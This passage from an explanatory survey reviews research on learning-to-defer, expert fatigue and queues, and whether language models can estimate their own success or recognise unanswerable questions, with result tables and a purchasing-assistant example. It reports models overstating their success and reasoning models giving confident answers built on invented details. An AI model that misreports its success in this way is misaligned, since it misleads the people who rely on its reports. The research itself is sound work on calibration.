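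The math label is lenient because it requires only one success in five attempts. A model that solves a question on 30 percent of its attempts has an 83 percent chance of meeting that standard, so it will usually learn to keep the question rather than defer, even though it would fail 70 percent of the time on a single attempt. A firm that needs one reliable answer would want a stricter label.

Yang and colleagues compared several ways of training on these labels. The simplest, *fine-tuning* on the labels alone, teaches the model to reproduce the word SELF-SOLVE or DELEGATE. Other versions add an explanation written by the model itself or by a stronger one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own reasoning and a decision, and receives a reward of 1 if the decision matches the label and −1 if it doesn't.

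Training a model to assess its own ability can change that ability, so Yang and colleagues had each trained model attempt the questions again and compared its decisions with the new results. They scored the decisions by *macro-F1*, which averages the model's scores for answering and delegating. Each score falls when the model makes that choice wrongly or fails to make it when it should. A model that never delegates scores at most 0.5.

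| Model | Math, before | Math, after reinforcement learning | Science, before | Science, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| OLMo2-13B | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

Reinforcement learning also preserved the models' ability to solve problems, at an average of 100.8 percent of its earlier level on math and 102.0 percent on science. Fine-tuning on bare labels preserved only 33.7 percent on math and 19.9 percent on science, and Qwen3-1.7B kept about a tenth of its math ability. A model fine-tuned this way has learned labels that describe what it could solve before the training reduced its ability.

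Within the Qwen3 family, the larger models ended with lower scores, so it isn't clear that the method would work as well on today's leading systems, which are far larger. The method's advantage over older ones also lies partly in using less compute. On math, Qwen3-4B scored 0.80 after training, compared with 0.78 for checking the agreement among five sampled answers, but the trained model needed only about 151 tokens to decide and didn't have to solve the problem first.

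The math set mixed grade-school and competition problems, so a model could score well just by recognizing which test a question came from. To check this, Yang and colleagues shuffled each model's decisions among questions from the same test. Macro-F1 fell by 3 to 10 points, so the models had learned something about individual questions. But most of the score remained, which suggests that much of the skill is telling easy sources from hard ones.

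The skill transferred better from science to math than from math to science. After training only on science, Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.79 on math and Qwen3-4B scored 0.78. After training only on math, they scored 0.63 and 0.51 on science. On a separate set of olympiad-level problems, the math-trained Qwen3-4B kept 90.7 percent of the easiest questions and 5.8 percent of the hardest.

On 722 Python programming problems that neither model had trained on, the best transferred scores were 0.64 for Qwen3-1.7B, up from 0.36, and 0.63 for Qwen3-4B, up from 0.41. The models still kept 83 and 89 percent of the problems instead of deferring, though they solved only 58 and 68 percent in a single attempt. Each model's decisions matched its own success on each problem better than an unrelated model's, so the models weren't relying only on a general sense of difficulty.

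Science and programming were new subjects for a math-trained model, but every task had a fixed answer, and none involved a changed market or an opponent who reacts to the model. The method would also be hard to apply in those settings, because it needs several scored attempts at the same question, and a firm can negotiate a particular contract only once.

The labels also record only the model's own success, not whether the recipient can solve the question, so the model can't apply the full deferral rule. This mattered little when Yang and colleagues sent the delegated math questions to a much larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B. Qwen3-1.7B alone was 60 percent accurate, the large model alone 86 percent, and the combination 73 percent. Delegating the same number of questions at random gave 65 percent. But if the recipient is no better at the questions the small model finds hard, delegating them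 uses extra resources without improving accuracy.

### Experts who tire, queue and leave

The basic theory assumes that the expert's accuracy stays the same, which is often untrue of people. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.74 percent in the early morning and 71.70 percent in the late morning.

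Mou and colleagues built a system that uses the expert's recent results to help decide whether to defer. They tested it on simulated experts, including some whose accuracy followed that of real people labeling photographs. For the person whose accuracy declined most sharply, the combined accuracy of the system and the expert rose from 90.4 percent with ordinary deferral to 93.7 percent. The gain was about 0.9 percentage points for the person whose accuracy was steadiest.

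Most of the improvement came from learning when the expert usually gets worse. Withholding all feedback about the expert's answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points, as long as the expert followed the same pattern as in training. Feedback mattered more when the expert had an unexpected lapse. The learned fatigue schedule applies only under conditions like those in training, so the system would misjudge when the expert is tired if the expert switched to the night shift.

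Deferring a case to a busy expert can also delay later cases. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes this delay in the cost of deferring. Suppose a wrong answer costs $1,000. If sending a case to an idle expert costs $100, the system should defer when its chance of being right is below 90 percent. If a long queue raises that cost to $400, the threshold falls to 60 percent. The system should therefore defer a case it has a 75 percent chance of getting right when the expert is idle, but not when the queue is long.

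In their setting, the system learns the right answer only for the cases it defers. If it wrongly estimates its accuracy at 90 percent, as in the tariff example, it keeps the cases and never gets the answers that would correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues' algorithm therefore starts with a pessimistic estimate of the language model's accuracy and raises it only as expert reviews come in.

The algorithm assumes that the experts are always right and that the model's accuracy at each level of confidence doesn't change. If a tariff takes effect after the algorithm has accepted a confidence level as safe, it may not defer those cases even though it should start doing so again. Mou and colleagues describe the same problem with changes in the expert, since a system that rarely defers can't detect when a tired expert has recovered. They suggest deferring occasionally just to gather feedback.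 If the firm sent one confident case in twenty to a reliable reviewer, about 10 of the next 200 such cases would be checked. After the tariff, around five of those 10 would be errors, compared with the one implied by the system's confidence.

In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) let experts come and go and change in accuracy. Their system gets feedback only on the option it picks, so it sometimes picks at random to learn about the others. Under certain assumptions, they proved a bound on how much worse it does than the best single rule chosen in hindsight. The bound on the average gap shrinks with the cube root of the number of cases, so a thousand times as many cases make it ten times smaller. The proof allows conditions to vary but requires the whole sequence of cases to be fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover a supplier who adapts to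 the system's decisions.

Of these methods, the closest to the tariff problem is the forecasting system in *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The system estimates which of several hidden regimes is in force, and how the true value and each expert's forecast behave in that regime. It consults an expert when the expert's expected squared error plus the consultation fee is lower than its own expected squared error. It also uses the forecasts it receives to learn about experts it hasn't consulted. For example, if two analysts' forecasts have a correlation of 0.8 within a regime, seeing one reduces the variance of the system's prediction of the other by 64 percent.

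On three real datasets, the method had a lower average cost than eight alternatives that learn only from the results of their own choices. It learns the regimes from an archive that records every available expert's forecast alongside the true value, and its guarantees hold only if the resulting models are accurate. An archive that covers earlier tariffs could prepare the method for a new one, but if nothing similar has happened before, it has no accurate estimate of how good the analysts' forecasts will be. The theory also assumes that consulting an expert doesn't change the value being forecast, so it doesn't cover the firm's unusually large order.

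### Whether the recipient does better

In all these methods, deferral helps only when the person or model that takes over does better than the system that defers. Human experts may not do better when conditions change, because they also learn from the past. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, twenty years of experience are not a reason to trust a buyer's intuition about a market that changed last month. A stronger AI model may not do better either if its training also ended before the tariff.

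Forecasting tournaments offer some evidence, since their questions concern events that haven't happened yet. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasters on the platform Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 93 percent of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

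Other comparisons suggest the same. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI models with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single round in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. It doesn't apply to the Metaculus result, where people and AI systems competed in the same season. A year after writing that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, de Neufville (2026) considers them close in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, though de Neufville works with an AI forecasting company.

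The average scores therefore give little support for sending every difficult forecast to a person. The choice of person still matters, because four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system in Wilson's comparison. The choice of AI system matters too, since a team of all 274 AI forecasters trailed the professionals by about 12 points, far more than the ten best AI forecasters did.

Deferral can also help when a model and a person have the same average accuracy. Suppose a model is right on 80 percent of routine questions and 60 percent of questions about sudden policy changes, while a person has the opposite record. If there are equally many of each, both average 70 percent, but sending each question to whichever forecaster is better on that type gives 80 percent. An overall tournament score can't show whether people have such an advantage on questions where the past is a poor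 guide, which a firm would need to know after a tariff.

A human recipient's accuracy also depends on how they work with the system. People may accept a machine's suggestions too readily, which psychologists call *automation bias*, or disregard its useful advice, which they call *algorithm aversion*. Either can undermine a deferral rule that is correct in theory.

Madras and colleagues assume that the decision maker judges a deferred case independently. Suppose the model is right on 50 percent of the deferred cases and the buyer, working alone, is right on 75 percent. If the buyer sees the model's draft forecast and simply adopts it 40 percent of the time, the buyer's accuracy falls to 65 percent. With a penalty of 0.20 for asking, the firm would then do better not to defer.

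The theory also assumes that the model's prediction stands when it doesn't defer. If the model is right 90 percent of the time on the cases it keeps, and a distrustful buyer who is right 75 percent of the time redoes them all, the firm gets 25 errors per 100 cases instead of 10. Barring the buyer from overruling the model would prevent this, but it would also remove a safeguard when the model's estimate of its own accuracy is wrong. Mou and colleagues recommend that experts keep the power to overrule it. A firm should therefore measure the buyer's accuracy in real working conditions, with the same drafts on the screen and the same freedom to overrule them.

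Deferring to a person may also help when that person predicts prices no better than the model. The buyer can reduce the loss by asking the supplier for evidence, inviting bids from other sellers or splitting a large order. Engineers can account for this benefit in the deferral rule by measuring the cost of the final outcome instead of counting wrong forecasts. The buyer loses this advantage if the assistant has the authority to take the same steps.

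## Whether language models can predict their own success

The deferral rule depends on p, the model's chance of being right. Engineers can estimate p from a record of scored cases or train a model to judge it, but asking the model itself takes the least work. Before the purchasing assistant starts comparing bids, the firm could ask it how likely it is to find the best one, and give the job to a human buyer if its estimate is low.

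The firm could also ask the model for an estimate halfway through the job or at the end. An estimate before the attempt can prevent all the wasted work of a failure, but the model can base it only on the task description. During the attempt, the model can also use evidence such as error messages and missing files, and the firm can still stop the work early. An estimate after the attempt saves no work, but it can keep the firm from using a bad result.

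*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested two ways for a model to assess itself. For P(True), a model proposed an answer and then estimated the probability that it was correct. For P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", the researchers trained models to predict the probability that they could answer a question, without reference to any particular answer. The models predicted this well on familiar kinds of task. P(IK) also rose when the researchers supplied a relevant document or a hint to a math problem, which was appropriate because both make a right answer more likely. The models struggled to keep P(IK) calibrated on new kinds of task.

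### Before the attempt

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested all three moments, starting with estimates before the attempt. It used 1,140 Python programming tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. Each model estimated its chance of solving each task as a percentage, and attempted the task separately. The researchers warned in the prompt that failing after a positive prediction would be a very costly mistake. They turned off hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the task before giving its estimate.

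One study tested models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, and all of them overestimated their success rates. Most still tended to give higher estimates to tasks they could solve than to tasks they couldn't, with an AUROC above 0.5. More capable models were not generally better at predicting their success, except within the Claude family, where overconfidence fell with each more capable model and AUROC tended to rise. Even so, most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

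The newest models in those experiments, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) reports results for GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with downloadable weights, and for two models small enough to run on a consumer device. The tasks involve typing commands into a computer, for example to configure a service or repair code. Each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone.

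| Model | Success rate, easier benchmark | Overestimate | Success rate, harder benchmark | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 points | 62.3% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 points | 31.5% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 points | 21.6% | 41 points |

All three models lowered their estimates on the harder benchmark. Tmax-9B's success rate fell by about 24 points and its average estimate by about 22, so its estimates tracked the difference in difficulty closely but were much too optimistic on both sets.

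A model's estimate could still be far off on an individual task. On one that involved logging in to a server with a token, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88 percent chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Both estimates were closer on another task, where Qwen3.5-9B estimated 18 percent and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 estimated 96 percent and succeeded 29 times.

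Suvarna and colleagues also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, where lower is better. On the easier benchmark, it was 0.21 for GLM-5.2 and between 0.30 and 0.40 for the small models. A program that always answered "50 percent" would score no worse than 0.25, so it would beat the small models. A program that always gave GLM-5.2's actual success rate, 72.8 percent, would score about 0.20, slightly better than GLM-5.2 itself. A firm would have a good idea of that rate after scoring a few hundred similar tasks. For familiar work, then, a track record may be more useful than the model's own estimate, although that record would be out of date after a tariff.

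*Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) asks a model whether it can answer a question accurately and, without letting it write anything, measures the probability it gives to "yes". The full method takes this probability at many layers of the network and at several words of the prompt, then averages the results into a score, giving the most weight to the last layer and the last word. It needs no extra training. A program could look up documents or call a larger model only when the score is low.

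For the smallest model Chen and colleagues tested, with 3.8 billion parameters, their method had an AUROC of about 0.65 on trivia and 0.61 on science questions. On grade-school math, the probability of "yes" at the last layer and word had an AUROC of only 0.53. Perhaps it is hard to tell from a math question which step the model will get wrong. They limit the method to questions with clear-cut answers, which excludes many of the decisions a purchasing assistant has to make.

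### When a failed attempt costs money

In their next experiment, Barkan and colleagues had each model act as a programming contractor. It received nine contracts one after another, each for a single Python task. For each, it estimated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. An accepted contract earned $1 if the code passed all its tests and cost $1 if it didn't. The earlier contracts and their results stayed in the conversation, and the researchers instructed the model to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

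The researchers drew the contracts from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. They used all 512 (2⁹) possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable tasks over nine contracts, so half the contracts at each position were solvable. On average, a model that accepted or declined every contract would earn nothing, while one with perfect judgment would earn 50 cents per contract, or $4.50 over the nine. Because there were no borderline tasks, the solvable and unsolvable ones were probably easier to tell apart than they would be in ordinary work.

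GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates or decisions over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline more, and by the fifth contract it was accepting about half, the ideal share. Its profit rose even though its AUROC didn't. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end, but Claude Opus 4, a larger model, did worse than any of the Sonnets. Every model's average estimate was still above 50 percent at the ninth contract, despite its earlier failures.

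A model can earn more without getting better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones, because its average profit per contract is half the difference between the share of solvable tasks it accepts and the share of unsolvable ones. A model that accepts 98 percent of the solvable tasks and 90 percent of the unsolvable ones earns 4 cents per contract. If it ranks the tasks the same way but accepts only those with a higher estimated chance of success, it might accept 65 percent of the solvable tasks and 35 percent of the unsolvable ones, and earn 15 cents. Its AUROC is about 0.71 in both cases.

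Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models' decisions made sense given their estimates. A contractor who cares only about average profit should accept any contract with more than a 50 percent chance of success. For each level of past winnings, the researchers looked for the threshold in estimated chance of success that best separated the contracts a model accepted from those it declined. Nearly all decisions were consistent with such a threshold, so the estimates predicted the models' decisions.

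The thresholds also indicate how much a model avoids risk. At the threshold p, accepting and declining are equally attractive, so

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w),

where w is the model's winnings and u(w) is how much they are worth to it. Suppose a model with no winnings has a threshold of 75 percent, and set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. Then 0.75 + 0.25 × u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) = −3, and losing a dollar counts three times as much as gaining one. All the models were risk averse to some degree, which explains how a modest drop in their estimates could lead them to decline many more contracts.

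The models chose fairly sensibly given their estimates, and they lost money mainly because those estimates were too high. A firm would want the same growing caution when losses start after a tariff. But the share of solvable tasks stayed at one half throughout the experiment, so the Sonnet models were correcting an optimism they had from the start, which is easier than noticing that an estimate is no longer accurate.

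### During the work and after it

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines an agent's confidence during a long task as the probability that the whole attempt will succeed, given everything that has happened so far. In earlier work, confidence referred to whether the current step was correct, but a long task usually has many routes to a solution. For example, a purchasing assistant can correctly start by checking the warehouse or by asking for quotes.

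In their last experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested five OpenAI and five Claude models on 499 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to fix a reported problem in an existing software project. A model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command or a Python script. After each call it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its work. The researchers told the models in the prompt that the purpose was to evaluate these estimates, not the solutions.

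For most models, the estimates did not improve as the models gained experience with each task, although the researchers had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became substantially less overconfident. In only four models, all from OpenAI, did the final estimates distinguish successes from failures significantly better than the first ones. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others, and sometimes worse.

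The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early in a task and later fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would eventually solve, which at first made success easier to predict. It rose more slowly on tasks they would fail, but the difference gradually disappeared. One possible reason is that an agent sees more signs of progress as it works, even on a task it will fail. An agent that has edited six files and passed tests it wrote itself has more such signs than one that has just started, even if it hasn't understood the problem.

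*Last Step Matters* (2026) also found that early confidence was a weak guide to the outcome of long tasks. Halfway through, average confidence was 77 percent, although only 31 percent of attempts succeeded. By the end, it had fallen to 65 percent. When the paper grouped the estimates by confidence level and averaged the size of each group's error, the result was 46 points halfway and 34 points at the end. These figures equal the gaps between average confidence and the success rate, which is possible only if no group's estimates were too low on average. A firm that stopped attempts only when confidence fell below 50 percent would therefore let many failing attempts continue.

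A model's internal activity may also predict success better than its stated confidence while it is working on a task. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, predicted success in two ways: from how a model's internal activity changed over an attempt, and from its activity when it chose an action. Both methods did better than predictions based on the model's output when tested on three small open models doing Bash, SQL and Python tasks.

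Models should find it easier to judge their success after finishing the work, because they can inspect the result. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, several Sonnet models were better at telling their successes from their failures when the prompt asked them to reflect on the work they had submitted. To test this kind of checking separately from the ability to do the work, Suvarna and colleagues collected 32 attempts at each task by Qwen3.5-9B and had each model choose the attempt most likely to have succeeded. On the easier benchmark, a random choice would have been right 42 percent of the time. A perfect judge would have been right 85 percent of the time, because some tasks had no successful attempt. Qwen3.5-9B reached 54 percent and GLM-5.2 reached 65 percent.

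On the task where Qwen3.5-9B had put its chance of success at 18 percent, it rated 31 of its 32 attempts as successful, though only one was. Its estimate before starting was much closer to its actual success rate than its ratings of the finished work were.

### Whether confidence causes abstention

A model's decisions could match its confidence without depending on it. For example, difficult wording might lead a model both to give a low estimate and to decline. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested whether decisions depend on confidence. The study had four phases and mainly used GPT-4o, with 1,000 factual questions converted to multiple choice with four options.

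In phase 1, GPT-4o had to answer, and it got 63.7 percent right. The researchers measured its confidence by the probability it gave to the option it chose, calibrated on a separate set of questions. This confidence had an AUROC of 0.90. They also asked the model to rate its confidence in words.

Phase 2 added a fifth option, to abstain, and GPT-4o chose it 56.6 percent of the time. It abstained more often on questions where its phase 1 confidence had been low, and was equally likely to answer or abstain when that confidence was about 77 percent. Confidence affected its choice about ten times as much as the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant documents did.

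But abstaining hardly improved GPT-4o's accuracy, which was 69.1 percent on the questions it still answered. If it had answered the same number of questions but picked those with the highest phase 1 confidence, it would have been right on roughly 94 percent of them. This estimate assumes that confidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. Confidence therefore influenced whether GPT-4o abstained, but the model used only a small part of the information in it. The prompt may partly explain this, because it warned that some questions might have no correct option, when in fact they all did.

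In phase 3, the researchers directly manipulated the confidence of Gemma 3 27B, an open model. They took its average internal activity on 25 high-confidence questions and subtracted the average on 25 low-confidence ones. They then added this difference to, or subtracted it from, the model's activity on 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2 percent of the questions without intervention, 7.0 percent with the strongest push toward high confidence, and 66.5 percent with the strongest push toward low confidence.

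The intervention clearly caused the change in abstention, but it's less clear whether it did so through the model's estimate of being right. The researchers chose the two groups of questions by the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining, so the difference between the groups includes a tendency to abstain for any reason. Gemma's confidence also predicted poorly whether it was right (AUROC 0.62).

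In phase 4, the researchers told the model to abstain if its confidence was below a threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100 percent. Models abstained more as the threshold rose, though not exactly as instructed. When GPT-4o's confidence was 80 percent, it should have answered at any threshold below 80 percent, but it abstained half the time at a threshold of 46 percent.

Kumaran and colleagues stated the threshold, whereas a model that is given only a penalty has to work out the threshold for itself. This difference may help explain why Wang and colleagues found that models almost never abstained, even when a wrong answer carried a large penalty. Kumaran and colleagues excluded one Llama model because it abstained on only 4 percent of questions in phase 2. Gemma largely did not follow the original phase 4 instruction, so they tried 20 rewordings and kept the one that produced the most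 abstention at the highest threshold. Their conclusion therefore applies to models and prompts that already produce a reasonable amount of abstention.

The confidence that models stated was less accurate than the confidence measured from probabilities. It still helped predict abstention in all four models, even after the researchers accounted for the more accurate measure. A model's decision to abstain can therefore depend partly on a less accurate signal when a better one is available.

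### Asking about effort, ability and skill

Psychologists who study how people judge themselves ask about more than confidence. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) took the same approach with 12 language models on 38 tasks. After each answer, the model rated its confidence, the effort the task took, its ability and its understanding from 1 to 10. It also gave three ratings related to emotion, such as how pleasant the task was.

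Effort and ability ratings usually predicted failure better than confidence did, while emotional ratings helped little. The best rating for each model beat confidence by an average of 0.07 to 0.10 in AUROC, depending on the type of model and the difficulty of the tasks. Choosing the best rating after seeing the results somewhat favors the alternatives to confidence, but effort and ability won consistently. Effort was most informative on reasoning tasks. Confidence and ability did better on tasks that mainly required recalling a fact, which makes sense because recalling a wrong fact takes no more work than recalling a right one.

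The researchers then had six models consider these ratings before answering difficult questions or abstaining. The table gives the percentage of answered questions each model got right.

| Model | Must answer | May abstain | Considers confidence first | Considers effort first | Considers confidence, effort and ability first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.2 | 32.2 | 35.2 | 39.4 | 41.5 |
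| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2 | 44.4 | 45.7 | 46.9 | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.2 mini | 38.5 | 44.8 | 45.6 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.4 | 52.5 | 52.8 | 53.0 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 27.7 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 29.4 | 29.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.6 | 27.4 | 27.8 | 27.0 | 29.3 |

Taking effort into account helped Claude considerably and DeepSeek a little, made almost no difference to three other models, and slightly hurt Llama. The estimates Gemini gave before answering became more informative, but it still rarely abstained.

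A model's effort ratings might reflect only how hard a question looks, without any access to the model's own processing. But larger models reported less effort on the same tasks, and the ratings still predicted failure after the researchers accounted for the length of the question and the answer, which is some evidence against that explanation. Bhattacharyya and colleagues leave open whether the ratings reflect real self-monitoring, though a firm can use them in either case.

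A firm may also want to know whether a model suits a type of work before using it for that work. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, using 316 prediction tasks from 31 datasets, such as predicting from survey answers whether a person has high blood pressure. For the 31 main tasks, they described the data to four models and asked each to rate its skill or predict its own score. For the three smaller models, these ratings had little or no relation to performance. GPT-4o's ratings were somewhat informative, but its predictions on unlabeled examples were a better guide to how well it would perform.

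The best simple measure was how much a model's predictions varied from person to person. A model that gives everyone about a 40 percent risk of high blood pressure is probably not distinguishing between people. This spread accounted for 60 percent of the variation in GPT-4o's performance across datasets, and 27 percent in a small Llama model's. Measuring it requires examples but no correct answers, so a firm could use it to rule out unsuitable tasks at little expense.

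Good performance on one task was weak evidence of good performance on another, even within the same dataset. For GPT-4o mini, only 19 percent of the variation in performance was between datasets, and the rest was between tasks that used the same data. A purchasing assistant that predicts delivery delays well may therefore be poor at predicting prices from the same invoices. Checking the spread of its forecasts wouldn't show that a tariff had made them wrong, because they could vary as much as before.

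### Hard tasks and changed tasks

Nearly all of these experiments use fixed tasks with checkable answers, such as writing software that must pass a set of tests. A model can predict its success on such tasks well by recognizing which ones are hard. But a new tariff can make a price forecast less reliable without making the task look harder, so a model that relies on apparent difficulty would have no reason to lower its estimate of success.

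Ren and colleagues' tasks are closer to forecasting, because two people with identical records can have different outcomes. For each task, the researchers also tested whether a model's predictions near 0 or 100 percent were more likely to be right than its other predictions. They often were, but mainly on tasks the model was already good at. On tasks it was bad at, its confidence was also a poor guide to its errors, so confidence may be least reliable where a firm needs it most. This is partly unavoidable, since a model that can't tell high-risk people from low-risk ones has little basis for being more certain about some of them.

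A small variation on the contract experiment would test whether a model can notice a change as well as judge difficulty. After the fifth contract, the client could start rejecting a style of code it used to accept, while the task descriptions stayed the same. A model that judged only difficulty would keep accepting contracts and lose money, but one that learned from its results would start declining them, as Claude Sonnet 3.5 did, or better, ask the client what had changed.

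## Whether language models can tell what kind of question they face

To treat a changed market differently from a stable one, a model has to identify what kind of question it faces as well as how hard the question looks. A language model that can't justify an answer might classify the question as one it lacks the knowledge to answer, one that nobody could answer, or one that is badly posed.

Suppose a manager asks the purchasing assistant what discount the supplier gives on 5,000 brackets. If the assistant has never seen the discount table, it lacks knowledge and should look the table up. If the manager asks what brackets will cost on a particular day ten years from now, there is nothing to look up, and the assistant can honestly give only a wide range. If the manager asks for the total price of an order without giving its size, the assistant should ask for the size. A model that confuses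 these cases can respond badly even when it detects a problem, for example by searching for the future price instead of giving a range.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

More information can reduce *epistemic* uncertainty, such as doubt about the year the supplier opened, but not *aleatoric* uncertainty, such as doubt about the next throw of a fair die.

In work on language models, the term aleatoric often covers unclear questions as well as random outcomes. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who won the championship in 2024?", where no amount of sports knowledge reveals which championship the user meant. This groups vague questions with throws of a die, although the user can clear up only the former. The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is still useful in practice because, as Nahum and colleagues note,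 ambiguity calls for a clarifying question or abstention, while missing knowledge calls for hedging, a search tool or a better model.

Uncertainty about next year's exchange rate between the dollar and the euro is hard to divide into missing knowledge and chance. Some of it is epistemic, because a forecaster could study the central banks' plans more closely. Some of it looks like chance, because the rate will depend on events that haven't happened yet. But nobody can draw the line between the two, since an event that seems random to one forecaster may be predictable to another with a better theory. A published forecast can also move the rate if enough traders believe it and trade on it. The outcome then depends partly on what the forecaster publishes, which is neither missing knowledge nor chance.

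Even measuring ambiguity alone is difficult. A common method clarifies the question in several ways, has a model answer each version, and compares the answers:

ambiguity = entropy of all the answers − average entropy of the answers to each version.

Suppose a manager asks what a bracket costs, which could equally mean the list price or the price after the discount. If the model knows both prices, its answers split evenly between them, which gives an entropy of 0.69. When the question specifies which price is meant, the answers never vary, so their entropy is 0 and the ambiguity is 0.69.

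Nahum and colleagues prove that this method can underestimate or overestimate a question's ambiguity when the model is ignorant or inconsistent. If the model has never seen the discount table, it may give the list price for both versions, so the measured ambiguity is 0 even though the question is ambiguous. If two clarifications mean the same thing but their wording leads the model to different answers, the measured ambiguity is above 0 even though there was nothing to clarify.

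One way to detect ambiguous inputs without generating answers is to have a model list possible clarifications and use their semantic entropy as the ambiguity score. On three benchmarks, this method separated ambiguous from clear inputs with an average AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.61 for methods that use answers. It takes much less computation, but both scores are closer to chance (0.5) than to reliable detection.

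### AbstentionBench

Most experiments test whether models recognize *answerability*, meaning whether anyone could justify an answer to the question as posed. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions from 20 datasets, including more than 35,000 unanswerable ones. These fall into six overlapping categories, shown here with invented examples.

| Category | Example | Closest judgment |
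|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | What will steel cost in the year 2100? | Nobody could know |
| Subjective | Which supplier is the most pleasant to deal with? | Nobody could know |
| Stale | What is the tariff on steel today? | I don't know |
| False premise | Why did the supplier stop selling brackets? (It still sells them.) | Badly posed |
| Underspecified context | An invoice omits the quantity, and the user wants the total | Badly posed |
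| Underspecified intent | What does a bracket cost? | Badly posed |

A response counted as an abstention if the model answered that it didn't know, expressed uncertainty or pointed out a flaw in the question. For some math and science questions, the researchers created the flaw by deleting everything before the final question. A small language model classified each response as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human labels on 88 percent of a sample.

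Results varied widely between datasets. Models did almost perfectly on one collection of well-known unknowns but abstained on almost none of the unanswerable questions in a medical dataset. Size made almost no difference among Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters.

Kirichenko and colleagues also studied *reasoning models*, which developers train to write out a long chain of thought before answering. Two of these models abstained 24 percent less on average than the versions without reasoning training, even on math and science. Longer reasoning made them more accurate but generally made them abstain even less. Often a model expressed doubt in its reasoning and then gave a definite final answer, sometimes based on a detail it had made up.

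The 24 percent figure comes from two open models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1. The best-known models in the study, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now well behind the leading systems.

### Newer models

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 on parts of AbstentionBench. Wizwand's leaderboard page *Abstention on AbstentionBench UMWP* (2026) lists the results for flawed math problems, and companion pages cover stale facts, unknown answers and questionable assumptions. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained.

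| Type of question | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown answers | 95.7 | 100 | 82.6 |
| Flawed math problems | 67.9 | 62.3 | 62.3 |
| Questionable assumptions | 59.3 | 55.6 | 66.7 |
| Stale facts | 35.7 | 73.2 | 19.6 |

These percentages match whole numbers out of 23, 53, 27 and 56 questions, so the samples were probably small, and a gap of a few points means little. The gaps on stale facts are too large to dismiss. Stale questions are the most similar of the four types to the tariff case, because their right answer has changed since training. On that dataset, Gemini 3 was the most accurate of the three models on questions with a known answer, but it abstained on only a fifth of the questions it should have declined.

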